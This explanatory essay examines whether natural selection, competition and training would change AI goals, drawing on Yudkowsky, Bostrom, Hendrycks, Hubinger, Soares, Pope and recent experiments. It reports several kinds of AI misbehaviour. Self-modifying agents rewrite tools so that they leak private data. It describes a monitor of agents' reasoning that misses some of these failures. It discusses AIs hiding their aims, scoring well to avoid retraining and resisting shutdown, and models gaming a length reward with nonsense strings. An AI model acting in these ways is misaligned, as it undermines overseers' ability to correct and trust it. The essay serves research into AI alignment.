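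The changes usually looked sensible. An agent that combined information from several sources to complete one task might make this a rule for all future tasks, and then disclose private details to somebody who should not have them. One agent rewrote a tool that removed sensitive information by default so that it did so only on request. Yudkowsky expected a self-modifying AI to reject changes that would harm its goals because it could foresee the harm. These agents had enough foresight to improve their work, but often did not anticipate what a change would do in a different situation.

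Das and colleagues also tried to catch failures by monitoring one model's written reasoning. Their monitor prevented 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures from rewritten instructions or memory methods, but only 55% of those from rewritten tools. An agent can call a faulty tool for a harmless reason and still do harm.

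## Would competition among AIs bring natural selection back?

The arguments about AIs that rewrite themselves concern one agent at a time. Even if these arguments are correct and every AI keeps its goals through every revision, the mixture of goals in the world could still change, because AIs with some goals might gather resources or copy themselves faster than AIs with others. Most of the world's resources would then eventually serve whichever goals happened to favour growth.

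The geneticist George Price found an equation for the speed of such a change. In its simple form, it is

change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄*.

Here *z* is how much of the trait each member of a population has, *w* is that member's reproductive success, and *w̄* is the average success. Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is zero if members with more of the trait do no better than the rest. The simple form assumes that offspring have exactly the same amount of the trait as their parents.

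Suppose that some AIs reinvest everything they earn, while the others spend a little on something that people value. The reinvestors begin with 1% of all resources and grow by 10% per period, and the others grow by 9%. If *z* is 1 for reinvestors and 0 for the rest, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.000099. Dividing by the average success, 1.0901, gives a rise of 0.00009, so the reinvestors' share goes from 1% to 1.009%. But the ratio between the two groups grows by a factor of 1.10/1.09 in every period, and the reinvestors hold half of everything after

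ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.09) = 503 periods.

The time depends heavily on the difference in growth.

| Growth of the AIs that start with 1% | Growth of the rest | Periods until they hold half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | About 500 |
| 10% | 5% | About 100 |
| 10% | None | About 50 |
| 100% | None | About 7 |

Natural selection depends on how well competitors do relative to one another. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gave the example of a "Frodo" gene that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene does not become more common, because those without it benefit equally. Similarly, an AI that used its own resources to prevent a disaster for all AIs would lose ground to those that did not contribute.

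A goal might survive competition if an AI delays acting on it. An AI that wants to help people in the distant future can reinvest everything now and help them later. If all AIs do this, whatever they want, their growth no longer correlates with their goals, so selection cannot favour one goal over another. But this works only for goals that can be postponed, since an AI that wants to relieve pain today has to spend resources today.

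### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what people might lose in this way. He had circulated a draft in May 2001, a month before *Creating Friendly AI* came out. His main examples were uploads, human minds that run on computers after a detailed scan of the brain. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would not need to grow up, so the population might double in days or less.

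In one scenario, uploads buy abilities instead of using their own. An upload hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and finally a module that makes its personal decisions. More efficient competitors gradually displace uploads that insist on doing everything themselves. The economy might end up full of extremely capable systems, with no conscious being to enjoy the wealth. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete.

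Animals and people do many things that look wasteful, such as growing a peacock's tail or throwing a party, to show off qualities that others cannot easily see. Bostrom considered whether the need to impress others might preserve some of what we value, but doubted it. Many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce without sex. Uploads could also hire auditors to inspect their minds directly, which might use fewer resources than a display. And some displays, such as gang violence, are not worth preserving.

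He distinguished between losing everything to a competitor and having a shrinking share of the total. In the growth example, the slower AIs lose only share, since their resources increase in every period. Bostrom still considered this a disaster, because the faster group would use up resources throughout space that could have supported worthwhile lives. The loss is relative to what might have been, so people who cared mainly about keeping what they had might accept it.

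Exact copying would not prevent either outcome. Bostrom thought uploads could make copying errors as rare as they liked, but a mind can also change when it learns something, gains a new ability or combines modules in a new way. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead, and exact copying would preserve their preferences too. Selection among goals requires goals to pass reliably from one generation to the next, so it can work more efficiently the better each AI keeps its goals.

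### A singleton, or AIs that watch one another

Bostrom proposed changing which kinds of mind succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the minds that people wanted to preserve. In the growth example, a tax of one tenth on the reinvestors' gains would cut their growth from 10% to 9%. The covariance would then be zero, and their share would stay at 1%.

However, a country that imposed this tax would grow more slowly than one that didn't. The Price equation applies to countries as well as to AIs, so selection would start again among countries. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, and so has no outside competitors. It could be a world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code with ways to enforce itself, and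 it would not have to direct everyone's life.

He gave three reasons why a free market would probably not be enough. More productive minds might steal from the others or persuade governments to favour them. Some minds that valued love and play would come to value only efficiency, or have offspring that did, and an equal number would have to change the other way to replace them. Finally, many people might want minds that value love and play to exist in the distant future, but each would prefer somebody else to pay for them.

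Bostrom argued that nobody had good reason to rule out his bleak scenarios, though he did not claim they were likely. He also warned that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Competition might eventually displace an AI that served its makers' intentions badly, but a singleton has no competitors, so a mistaken goal could also last as long as the singleton.

In Yudkowsky's community of Friendly AIs, which would include old copies of the original, the AIs themselves would be responsible for the protection. Bostrom similarly suggested that uploads might appoint a trusted copy to reverse any change that had made them worse. Carl Shulman later described "superorganisms" made up of many copies of one emulated mind. People could test the copies' loyalties thoroughly, and each copy could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience had changed its values.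 A community like this would have little variation for selection to act on.

A community of AIs would also have to deal with outsiders and with members that hid their changes. This would be easiest at the start of the growth example, when the community held 99% of all resources, and much harder after 500 periods, when the two sides held equal shares. A community that reliably noticed and restrained every such AI would already be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The two proposals therefore differ more in how people might reach them than in what they require.

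Stefan Pernar took a very different view of selection in *Benevolence*, arguing that what humans call good simply reflects the moral beliefs that selection has not yet eliminated. He expected any AI that did not pursue fitness to lose out eventually to one that did. But he also feared that an AI with the goal of doing good might take this to mean increasing its own fitness, and turn all available matter into computers. He therefore wanted the AI's supergoal to be reducing people's involuntary suffering and helping them grow.

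By Pernar's own argument, such an AI would be at a disadvantage, because it would spend effort on people while a competitor could put that effort into growth. He did not explain what would hold the competitor back. His account of goodness is also hard to accept. Bostrom pointed out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but its victory would not be good.

### How much selection would there be?

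Perry Metzger, whom Yudkowsky quoted in his 2007 post, thought that getting rid of Darwinian evolution was "like trying to get rid of gravitation". He believed that selection would continue wherever resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be some selection, but asked how much. He argued that selection produces complex adaptations only under these conditions:

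- The members of a population replicate, and they differ substantially both in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce.
- The same characteristics go together with success for a long time.
- Offspring inherit these characteristics very accurately over many generations.
- New members frequently replace a large part of the population.

Companies compete and sometimes go bankrupt, but they do not reliably pass on their traits to the new firms they create. Much of a company's character comes from its leading managers, who cannot be copied into a new firm. If each firm passed on half of what made it distinctive, only about 6% would remain after four generations. Yudkowsky therefore thought that nearly all the complicated features of companies came from human intelligence, and very little from bankruptcy.

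Tiny machines that built copies of themselves could copy their instructions almost perfectly, especially if their makers followed a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. It proposed encrypting the instructions so that any error would scramble them completely. A machine might still pass on a fault without any change to its instructions, such as a missing atom in the arm that builds the next machine's arm. Yudkowsky imagined that this fault reduced the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds.

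The faulty machines would need about 100 million rounds of copying to double in number relative to the others. But if the machines doubled in every round, the descendants of a single machine would, after about 270 rounds, need more atoms than the visible universe contains. The machines would use up everything within reach before selection had any noticeable effect.

The growth example has a similar problem. Over 503 periods, even the slower AIs would multiply their resources about 7 billion billion times. Growth would have to stop long before then, and the reinvestors would never reach half of all resources unless the competition continued in some other way. It might, because computers wear out. If total resources stayed the same but the reinvestors replaced their old machines slightly more successfully than the others, their share could still rise along the same curve.

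A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that selection can have dramatic effects without producing anything complex. If each tiny machine had a separate part that told it when to stop copying itself, a single mutation that disabled this part could start an unlimited spread. The reader also suggested that a rare type of space coloniser might dominate the frontier simply because it expanded fastest.

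This objection matters for goal stability because selection can change how common each goal is without creating a new one. On Yudkowsky's scale of optimisation power, picking out a type that makes up 1% of a population takes only 6.6 bits. That is far too little to design a mind, but it is enough to determine which of 100 existing goals prevails. His conditions make it unlikely that blind selection would build elaborate new drives into AIs, but they do not rule out changes in how common the AIs' existing goals are.

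### Domesticated or wild?

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection was already acting on AIs. He based this on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Hendrycks expected competition to make companies and governments hand over more decisions to AIs and adopt whichever ones worked best. He thought these AIs would tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morality. In his view, careful developers could not prevent this alone, because others would build more selfish AIs that displaced theirs.

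The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accepted that AIs might meet Lewontin's conditions but denied that selfishness would follow. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet them, since they vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders have mostly favoured gentle dogs and stopped aggressive ones from breeding. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich thought AIs were still domesticated, because people decided which ones to develop and release.

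They also argued that fierce competition between companies need not produce dangerous products. Airlines compete for passengers who want to travel safely, and flying has become much safer. Nuclear power has also become safer, partly because of strict regulation. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between selfishness and success can be negative. Suppose that seeking power raises an AI's growth from 9% to 10% per period, but that people discover and shut down some of the power-seeking AIs. If people shut down 2% of them each period, their average growth falls to 7.8% and their share declines. If people shut down only 0.5%, their average growth is 9.45% and their share rises. The two effects balance at about 0.9%.

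The comparison with airlines therefore depends on people being able to notice the problem. Everyone hears about a crash, but an AI that understands how people select it might hide what it wants. Boudry and Friederich replied that an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where selfishness comes from. But Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently under test without having any intentions, because selection spread every mutation that his test missed. And once a few AIs have hidden aims, however they acquired them, selection only has to make those AIs more common.

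Boudry and Friederich acknowledged other limits. An army might breed AIs to be lethal, just as some breeders want aggressive dogs, so a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Developers also understand little of what happens inside their models. Plant breeders were in a similar position before modern genetics, and some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. Boudry (2025), in a shorter essay with the same title, added that thousands of years of breeding have not removed cattle's instinct for self-preservation or stopped dogs from biting.

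They agreed with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they went feral, that is, if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing time. But they doubted that this would bring back blind evolution for long, since highly intelligent AIs would probably plan their own development. Bostrom's argument shows why such planning might not be enough. Each AI could plan its own future carefully while none controlled the overall mix of AIs, just as every company in a market has a plan but nobody plans which companies will survive.

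### Could selection act inside a singleton?

The essay *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* argues that selection would continue inside a singleton, which is supposed to end selection by removing competitors. Any AI that maintained itself without human help would consist of many machines, which would wear out and need replacing. Programs and hardware designs that helped get themselves copied into the replacements would become more common, whatever the AI's original goal.

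The essay also criticises Yudkowsky for treating evolution mainly as random mutations that spread slowly from parents to offspring. Bacteria can pass genes to one another directly, and computers can pass on a program in milliseconds. An AI would create new programs whenever it learned something, without waiting for copying errors. Even a tiny replicator can redirect a much more capable system. For example, the parasite *Toxoplasma* makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, which helps it get into a cat and continue its life cycle there.

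Such an AI might not evolve even if some of its quadrillions of variants had an advantage, because the advantage could be too small to matter in the time available. This was true of the faulty machines in Yudkowsky's example of self-copying machines. It contradicts the essay's claim that anyone who denies such an AI would evolve must believe that no variant ever had the slightest advantage. A singleton could also keep variation low by comparing its parts with a stored design and repairing any differences.

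An AI could not use encryption and error correction to protect everything it learned, because learning is supposed to change it. Bostrom had raised this difficulty for uploads. The argument therefore identifies a real source of variation, but the essay does not calculate how strongly selection would act on it. Without that calculation, its prediction that such an AI would cause human extinction within a few hundred years at most has little support.

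It also points out that a gene's advantage can depend on circumstances, which makes any such forecast harder. The gene for sickle-cell disease helps people who carry one copy where malaria is common, but is a disadvantage elsewhere. An AI's advantage could also vary in this way. Suppose the reinvestors usually grow by 10% and the others by 9%, but in every tenth period a crisis costs the reinvestors 10% of their resources and leaves the others unchanged. The reinvestors then lose about 2% relative to the others every ten periods, so selection favours the more cautious AIs even though they grow more slowly in normal periods.

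### Which conditions hold in 2026?

AI systems now meet some of Yudkowsky's conditions easily. A computer can copy a model's billions of numerical settings exactly, and a simple check will reveal any error. Inheritance is therefore more accurate than in any living thing, but exact copying produces no variation by itself.

Inheritance between generations of models is much looser. Developers usually train a new model instead of copying the old one with small changes, and they borrow methods from several earlier models, including their competitors'. Boudry and Friederich noted that this borrowing tangles the lines of descent and weakens the comparison with ordinary natural selection. There have also been few generations. Boudry's example of a lineage, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, has three, whereas a new gene in a large animal population may need hundreds of generations to spread.

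AIs vary in many ways. Companies offer many different models, and other people modify those whose settings are public. Agents built on the same model can also come to differ, as Das and colleagues' self-modifying agents did. These differences can pass from one agent to another without anyone altering the model, as happened when some of Menon and colleagues' agents inherited drift.

People still make most of the decisions about which systems persist. Developers choose which models to train and when to withdraw them, and customers influence these choices through the models they pay for. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rule for choosing which agents became parents. Developers have less control over models with public weights, because they cannot withdraw copies that other people have kept.

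It is less clear whether any particular goal stays linked to success for long enough to matter. Customers reward AIs that seem useful, which usually works against open selfishness. But harmful shortcuts can also earn good ratings, as they did in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Customers could therefore select for AIs that are good at pleasing them, whether or not this serves the customers' interests.

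People who control which AIs are copied may also pay no attention to the AIs' goals. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders work towards a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which they keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Someone who runs 1,000 trading agents, and every month copies those that earned the most, controls their reproduction completely. But they are selecting for earnings, and will also spread any goal that happens to raise them.

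## Is a trained neural network more like an evolved organism or a designed machine?

In 2001 Yudkowsky considered two ways an AI might get its goals: programmers could write them, or a breeding tournament could produce them. Today's leading AI systems fit neither description well. Engineers choose the structure of a neural network, collect its training data and define its training criterion, the score used to adjust it. A computer then searches for good values of the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Nobody writes these numbers, and even the engineers can explain only a little of what the numbers do.

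The early arguments suggest that a trained neural network's goals will differ from its makers' intentions if it is more like an evolved organism, but there is less reason to expect this if it is more like a designed machine. Which comparison fits better depends partly on how the search used in training works.

### Following a slope

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. Take a network with a single weight *w* that multiplies its input by *w*. For an input of 2 the right answer is 10. If *w* is 3, the network answers 6, and its squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is

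2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16,

which means that the error will fall if *w* rises. The procedure moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it, say 0.05, so *w* becomes 3.8, the answer becomes 7.6 and the error drops to 5.76. Training repeats this step for a great many examples.

In a large network, a method called backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight at once, and needs only about twice as much computation as running the network. Getting the same information by mutating one weight at a time would require running a network with a billion weights a billion times.

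Gradient descent is therefore not blind variation, because the computer uses the slope to predict whether a change will help before making it. Gradient descent also corrects earlier errors, like the engineer who uses the lift formula to enlarge her wing. But the prediction holds only for small changes and only for the score on the current examples. The slope contains no information about what the network will do in situations that don't occur in training.

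Gradient descent also shares some of natural selection's difficulties. Suppose that five weights each start at 0.01 and improve the score only through their product, as the five genes for an eye were useful only together. The slope for each weight is proportional to the product of the other four, or 0.00000001, so training hardly changes them. However, gradient descent can adjust all five in one step, and no mating breaks up a combination that works.

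Breeding tournaments and gradient descent also differ in how they affect untested features. In a breeding tournament, mutations damage these features at a steady rate. In gradient descent, a feature that does not affect the score has zero slope, so training does not change it directly. Training may still alter it as a side effect, because the same weights serve many purposes.

### Random changes in a billion dimensions

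A simple calculation suggests that mutation could never compete with this. Each possible change to a network is a direction in a space with one dimension per weight. The overlap between two directions (the cosine of the angle between them) is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A random direction in *d* dimensions overlaps the gradient by, on average,

√(2/(π*d*)),

ignoring the sign. For a billion weights this is about 0.000025. A small random change therefore shifts the score by about 0.0025% as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half of all random changes make the score worse.

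Combining mutants, with each mutation weighted according to its bearer's score, helps more than trying more mutants and keeping the best one, which helps little. If the scores are exact and the changes are small, the overlaps are roughly as follows.

| Mutants | Overlap of the best mutant | Overlap of the weighted combination |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00006 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |

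The right-hand column describes evolution strategies, a form of directed evolution that dates from the 1960s. Combining mutations helps them for much the same reason that it helped MacKay's sexual populations, because many slightly useful mutations can end up in one descendant. By this calculation, a population of 30 should still be almost useless for a network with a billion weights.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights, meaning they adjusted models that had already been through their main training. In each round they made a population of 30 copies, added random noise to every weight in each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original model's weights by a sum of the 30 noise patterns, each scaled by its copy's score.

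In the task, Countdown, a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes the choices in high-scoring answers more likely.

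| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best result with PPO or GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In most cases, evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many scored answers. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights.

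The overlap calculation is still correct, but it matters only if every direction affects the score. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on relatively few combinations of weights. If there were 1,000 of these, a weighted combination of 30 mutants would overlap the gradient by about 17% within those 1,000 dimensions, and the rest of each random change would have almost no effect on the score. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and nobody has shown that this explanation is right.

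Evolution strategies were also compared with a weak baseline. When the right answer is supplied, backpropagation calculates a slope for every weight. PPO and GRPO get only a score for each complete answer, so, like evolution strategies, they have to estimate the slope from noisy samples, which puts the methods on fairly equal terms. Evolution strategies are also useful for criteria that are awkward to optimise with gradient methods. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train on a score for the relation between a model's answer and its separate statement about that answer. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares them with reinforcement learning in mathematics, and reports that a population of 30 was enough, contrary to the belief that the method needed thousands.

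A model that starts from random weights has much more to learn. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576, and found that large populations were necessary. With the largest population, their model needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a network trained by gradient descent. The two networks had different structures, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

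Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, if the mutations are small enough, the average update of an evolution strategy approaches the gradient step as the number of weights grows. With enough mutants, breeding can therefore take nearly the same step as gradient descent, though it needs much more computation. This makes it hard to classify training firmly as evolution or design from the search method alone. For goal stability, it matters more that both methods adjust a network according to its score, and that networks with different goals can earn the same score.

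### From training to goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the terms usually used for this problem. It calls the learning algorithm the base optimiser. Training may produce a network that does not optimise anything itself, such as one that sorts photographs by recognising patterns. It may also produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that searches among possible actions for those that rank high on some criterion of its own.

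Training selects a mesa-optimiser for its behaviour, so its objective need only lead to high scores on the training examples. Making this objective match the training criterion is called inner alignment. In the worst case, the network has a different objective and understands that training will change that objective if the network scores badly. It then has a reason to score well until training ends. This is the goal-preservation argument applied to an AI whose makers are still correcting it.

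Researchers disagree about how easily training finds such networks. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that gradient descent should rarely discover an algorithm that searches in a loop. Others have pointed out that gradient descent changes many weights together, and so might find complicated algorithms that natural selection could not reach through steps that are each useful. The question matters less for language models that reason in writing, since they can propose and compare plans in the text they write even if no single pass through the network contains a loop.

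Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), made the link to evolution explicit. He expected some AI eventually to become capable far outside the situations it had trained in, and called this a "sharp left turn". He argued that its abilities would carry over but its good behaviour would not, for the following reasons:

- The world corrects mistaken beliefs whatever an agent wants. A bridge falls down if its builder is wrong about steel, so many kinds of training lead towards the same good methods of reasoning.
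- Nothing corrects a goal in this way. A system can reason perfectly well in the service of almost any goal.
- Once a system reasons well enough, it will notice that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal, and its trained habit of accepting shutdown will give way.

His central example was human beings. Even after people could reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept their older drives and invented condoms.

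Soares explained that by the left turn he did not mean recursive self-improvement, since people had overtaken other animals without rewriting their brains. He named in advance some findings that would not reassure him, such as a language model that answers moral questions as well as other questions. His reasoning is sound, because knowing what people approve of is different from wanting it. But that reasoning leaves few observations that could count against his view before the left turn happens, which he admitted was inconvenient.

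Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main claim is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. One chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", returns to the human taste for sugar and adds that people prefer frozen ice cream to melted, although both contain the same energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to relate to its training just as oddly, so that nobody could predict them from the training criterion.

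### Did evolution train people at all?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope replied that the analogy compares the wrong things. Evolution adjusted genes, which specify the brain's learning rules and its rewards, such as pleasure and pain, but it did not adjust the connections in anyone's brain. Each brain then learned from its own experience and lost what it had learned when it died.

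Pope used rough numbers to show how much more often brains update than genes do. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution changes the genes once. In most species, almost all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, but people pass some of it on through speech, teaching and writing. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, that is about 120,000 updates for each evolutionary step, so Pope estimated that cultural progress is about 100,000 times faster than biological progress.

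On this account, the human leap did not require a sudden improvement in the brain. Learning within a lifetime had always been much more powerful than evolution, but most of what individuals learned was lost when they died, until culture let humans pass it on. AI developers have no similar loss to recover, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Pope cited OpenAI's report that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, which suggests that performance does not jump suddenly as computing power increases.

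His separate argument about goals was that human history does not show what happens when a system that has finished training is put in new situations. In the usual story, evolution trained people in one environment and they then went wrong in another. But a person who grows up near an ice-cream shop has a brain that learned there, with ice cream among its rewards, so she is the product of a new training run rather than an ancestral human moved to the present.

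Pope wrote that a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's failure would have to build an inner learner whose rewards omit what people want, give it about a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He thought no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about performance. He still considered a fast takeoff possible if AIs contributed to AI research or collected their own training data, but he expected people to learn about these risks from experiments on current systems rather than from prehistory.

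*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope dismissed too much. Knowing what caused an event, and that the same cause is absent elsewhere, does not prove that the event is irrelevant to everything else, and few people would apply such a strict standard to other historical comparisons. Culture alone also cannot explain why human technology accumulated, because young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders, yet chimpanzee technology has hardly accumulated. Something about human brains must have made the accumulation possible.

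Soares had expected the reply about culture and the reply that natural selection was not a very intelligent designer. In 2022 he chose not to argue the point at length, and said only that people who deny a hard problem will not solve it. This does not address Pope's mechanism. But he granted that people can foresee these difficulties and adjust how they train networks, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had.

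Developments since 2023 have weakened one part of Pope's case. Some agents now write notes for later use. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, kept a record of its successful strategies, which made it less safe. Such agents accumulate what they learn without any change to their weights, which looks more like culture than like one large training run. But people can read and delete the notes, so these agents do not meet Pope's condition of an inner learner without supervision.

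### A designer who left for 100,000 years

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by a different argument. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer named Ev, who lived 100,000 years ago and wanted people to have many surviving descendants. Ev wrote the brain's learning rules and chose its rewards, making injuries painful and sugar pleasant. She checked that her humans did well in Africa at that time, and then left.

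This version treats Ev as a programmer who writes a learning algorithm and a reward function, so Pope's objection about two levels no longer applies. When Ev returns today, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, using hormonal contraceptives, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games while sitting indoors. The rewards she designed all still work, but people have created choices she never considered when designing them.

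Pope could say that Ev's humans kept learning in each new environment, and so did not generalise badly from an old one. But this would not solve Ev's problem, because the rewards they learned from no longer led where she intended. A developer whose AI continues to learn after release could face the same problem.

Byrnes also thinks Pope left out part of what makes knowledge grow. People pass on ideas, but they also judge which ideas make sense, discard the bad ones and build on the rest. An AI that could do all this without people would keep moving itself into new situations where its developers could not have tested it.

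The biggest difference between Ev and a real developer is that Ev was absent, whereas developers can watch, inspect and retrain an AI. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that goals may generalise further than abilities, because it is easier to know what people want than to bring it about. A person can firmly oppose creating a deadly plague without knowing how to do it, and an AI could learn this attitude long before it had the skill. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI already has a desire to do what people want that will survive each change in its ideas and options. He thinks close supervision would help a great deal, but doubts that people will keep it up when AIs work faster than they do.

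### Was evolution's criterion met?

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but denies that human evolution ended badly. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he points out that there are more than 10,000 times as many people as members of a typical great ape species. If evolution's criterion is the number of copies of a species' genes, human intelligence was an enormous success, and contraception matters only through its effect on that number. Some people also consciously want descendants, and their genes would spread if everyone else stopped having children.

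He recognised that we could hardly have observed the opposite result, since a species too intelligent to reproduce would not be here to discuss it. He answered that in that case we would expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species, and we do not. This is weak support, because we would also see one success and no known failures if high intelligence had evolved only once.

Critics in the comments replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, not genes that make the species numerous. Yudkowsky's "Frodo" gene would not spread for the same reason. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but lowers everyone's fertility a little, will spread even if this drives the species to extinction. People do badly by the relative measure because most pass up easy ways to spread their genes. Byrnes notes,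 for example, that few men would pay their life savings to become sperm donors.

Both measures describe something real, and they correspond to different hopes about AI. Cannell's measure tracks whether the result was good by the outer criterion, whatever the inner motives, which is what a developer ultimately cares about. The relative measure shows whether the creatures themselves pursue the criterion, which matters for predicting what they will do with more power. A high score so far is less reassuring if it depends on circumstances that the creatures can change.

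In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that fitness was never the target of selection. Selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food or for sex, and fitness only measures how strongly it did so. People still have those traits, so they are doing what selection favoured in them, and by analogy an AI should mostly do what its training selected for. This is a fair description of the biology, but people took up condoms and junk food while keeping the traits that selection favoured, so the analogy should reassure developers only if training selects the traits they intended.

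### The analogy after the book

Several reviewers of the 2025 book focused on its use of evolution. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book's crux is the claim that AIs will be seriously misaligned however people train them, and argues that this claim is barely justified. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training is more like breeding than natural selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can test for gentleness directly, whereas nothing in nature tested people for an interest in genetic fitness. The breeding analogy is an improvement, but it implies that training, like breeding, can favour traits without anyone noticing.

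In *The Standard Analogy*, an invented dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the optimist argues from experience that engineers train networks for very specific tasks all the time, and the networks do those tasks. Soares would answer that he also predicts success within the range of training. His claim is about what happens far outside that range, where there is still little experience.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith questions a different step in the book's argument. Even if training gives AIs strange motives, it doesn't follow that those motives make them dangerous. He asks whether people can control an AI's motives and options well enough to use its work safely. This is a more modest aim than building an AI that shares all human values and could be left in charge of the future.

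A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* suggests that training a language model is more like a human childhood than human evolution, because a brain also starts with partly random connections and learns by prediction and reward from a great deal of language. The commenter would rather drop such analogies and study language models directly.

### Coins at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes the best-known early experiment on the goals that training produces. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin. The agent received 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

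The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level, pursuing something other than what it had been rewarded for in training. Training could not have corrected this, because running to the right and getting the coin had earned the same score in every level the agent had seen.

This is the kind of split that Hubinger and Soares had described, though the agent was a small network and nobody showed that it planned anything. It was also easy to repair, since agents made the mistake less often when some training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent went for coins anywhere in a level even if their positions had varied only within the rightmost fifth during training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue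 the coin although it was always at the right in training. That agent kept learning in the new levels, without being told its score there.

All these repairs depended on somebody knowing that the coin and the wall had always appeared together, but nobody can list all the things that always appeared together in a language model's training data.

### What trained language models pursue

A language model's behaviour can fit its designers' intention, its training criterion, or neither. The intention and the criterion usually require the same behaviour, so researchers look for tasks where they differ.

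Qiu and colleagues created such a task when they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers, scoring each answer only on how close its length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Asked for a primary colour, a model could get full marks with "Red" or with any three symbols. Some models trained with GRPO produced short strings of nonsense, which the researchers could prevent with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never produced such strings, even without the penalty. In one comparison where both methods achieved similar scores, the models trained with evolution strategies also departed only about half as far from the original model's behaviour.

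The more evolutionary method therefore stayed closer to the designers' intention here, the reverse of what the early writers would have expected. Qiu and colleagues think this is because the method favours weights that still score well when slightly altered, and a trick that depends on exact weights fails when noise is added to them. They have not tested this explanation, and the result comes from one model and four runs per setting.

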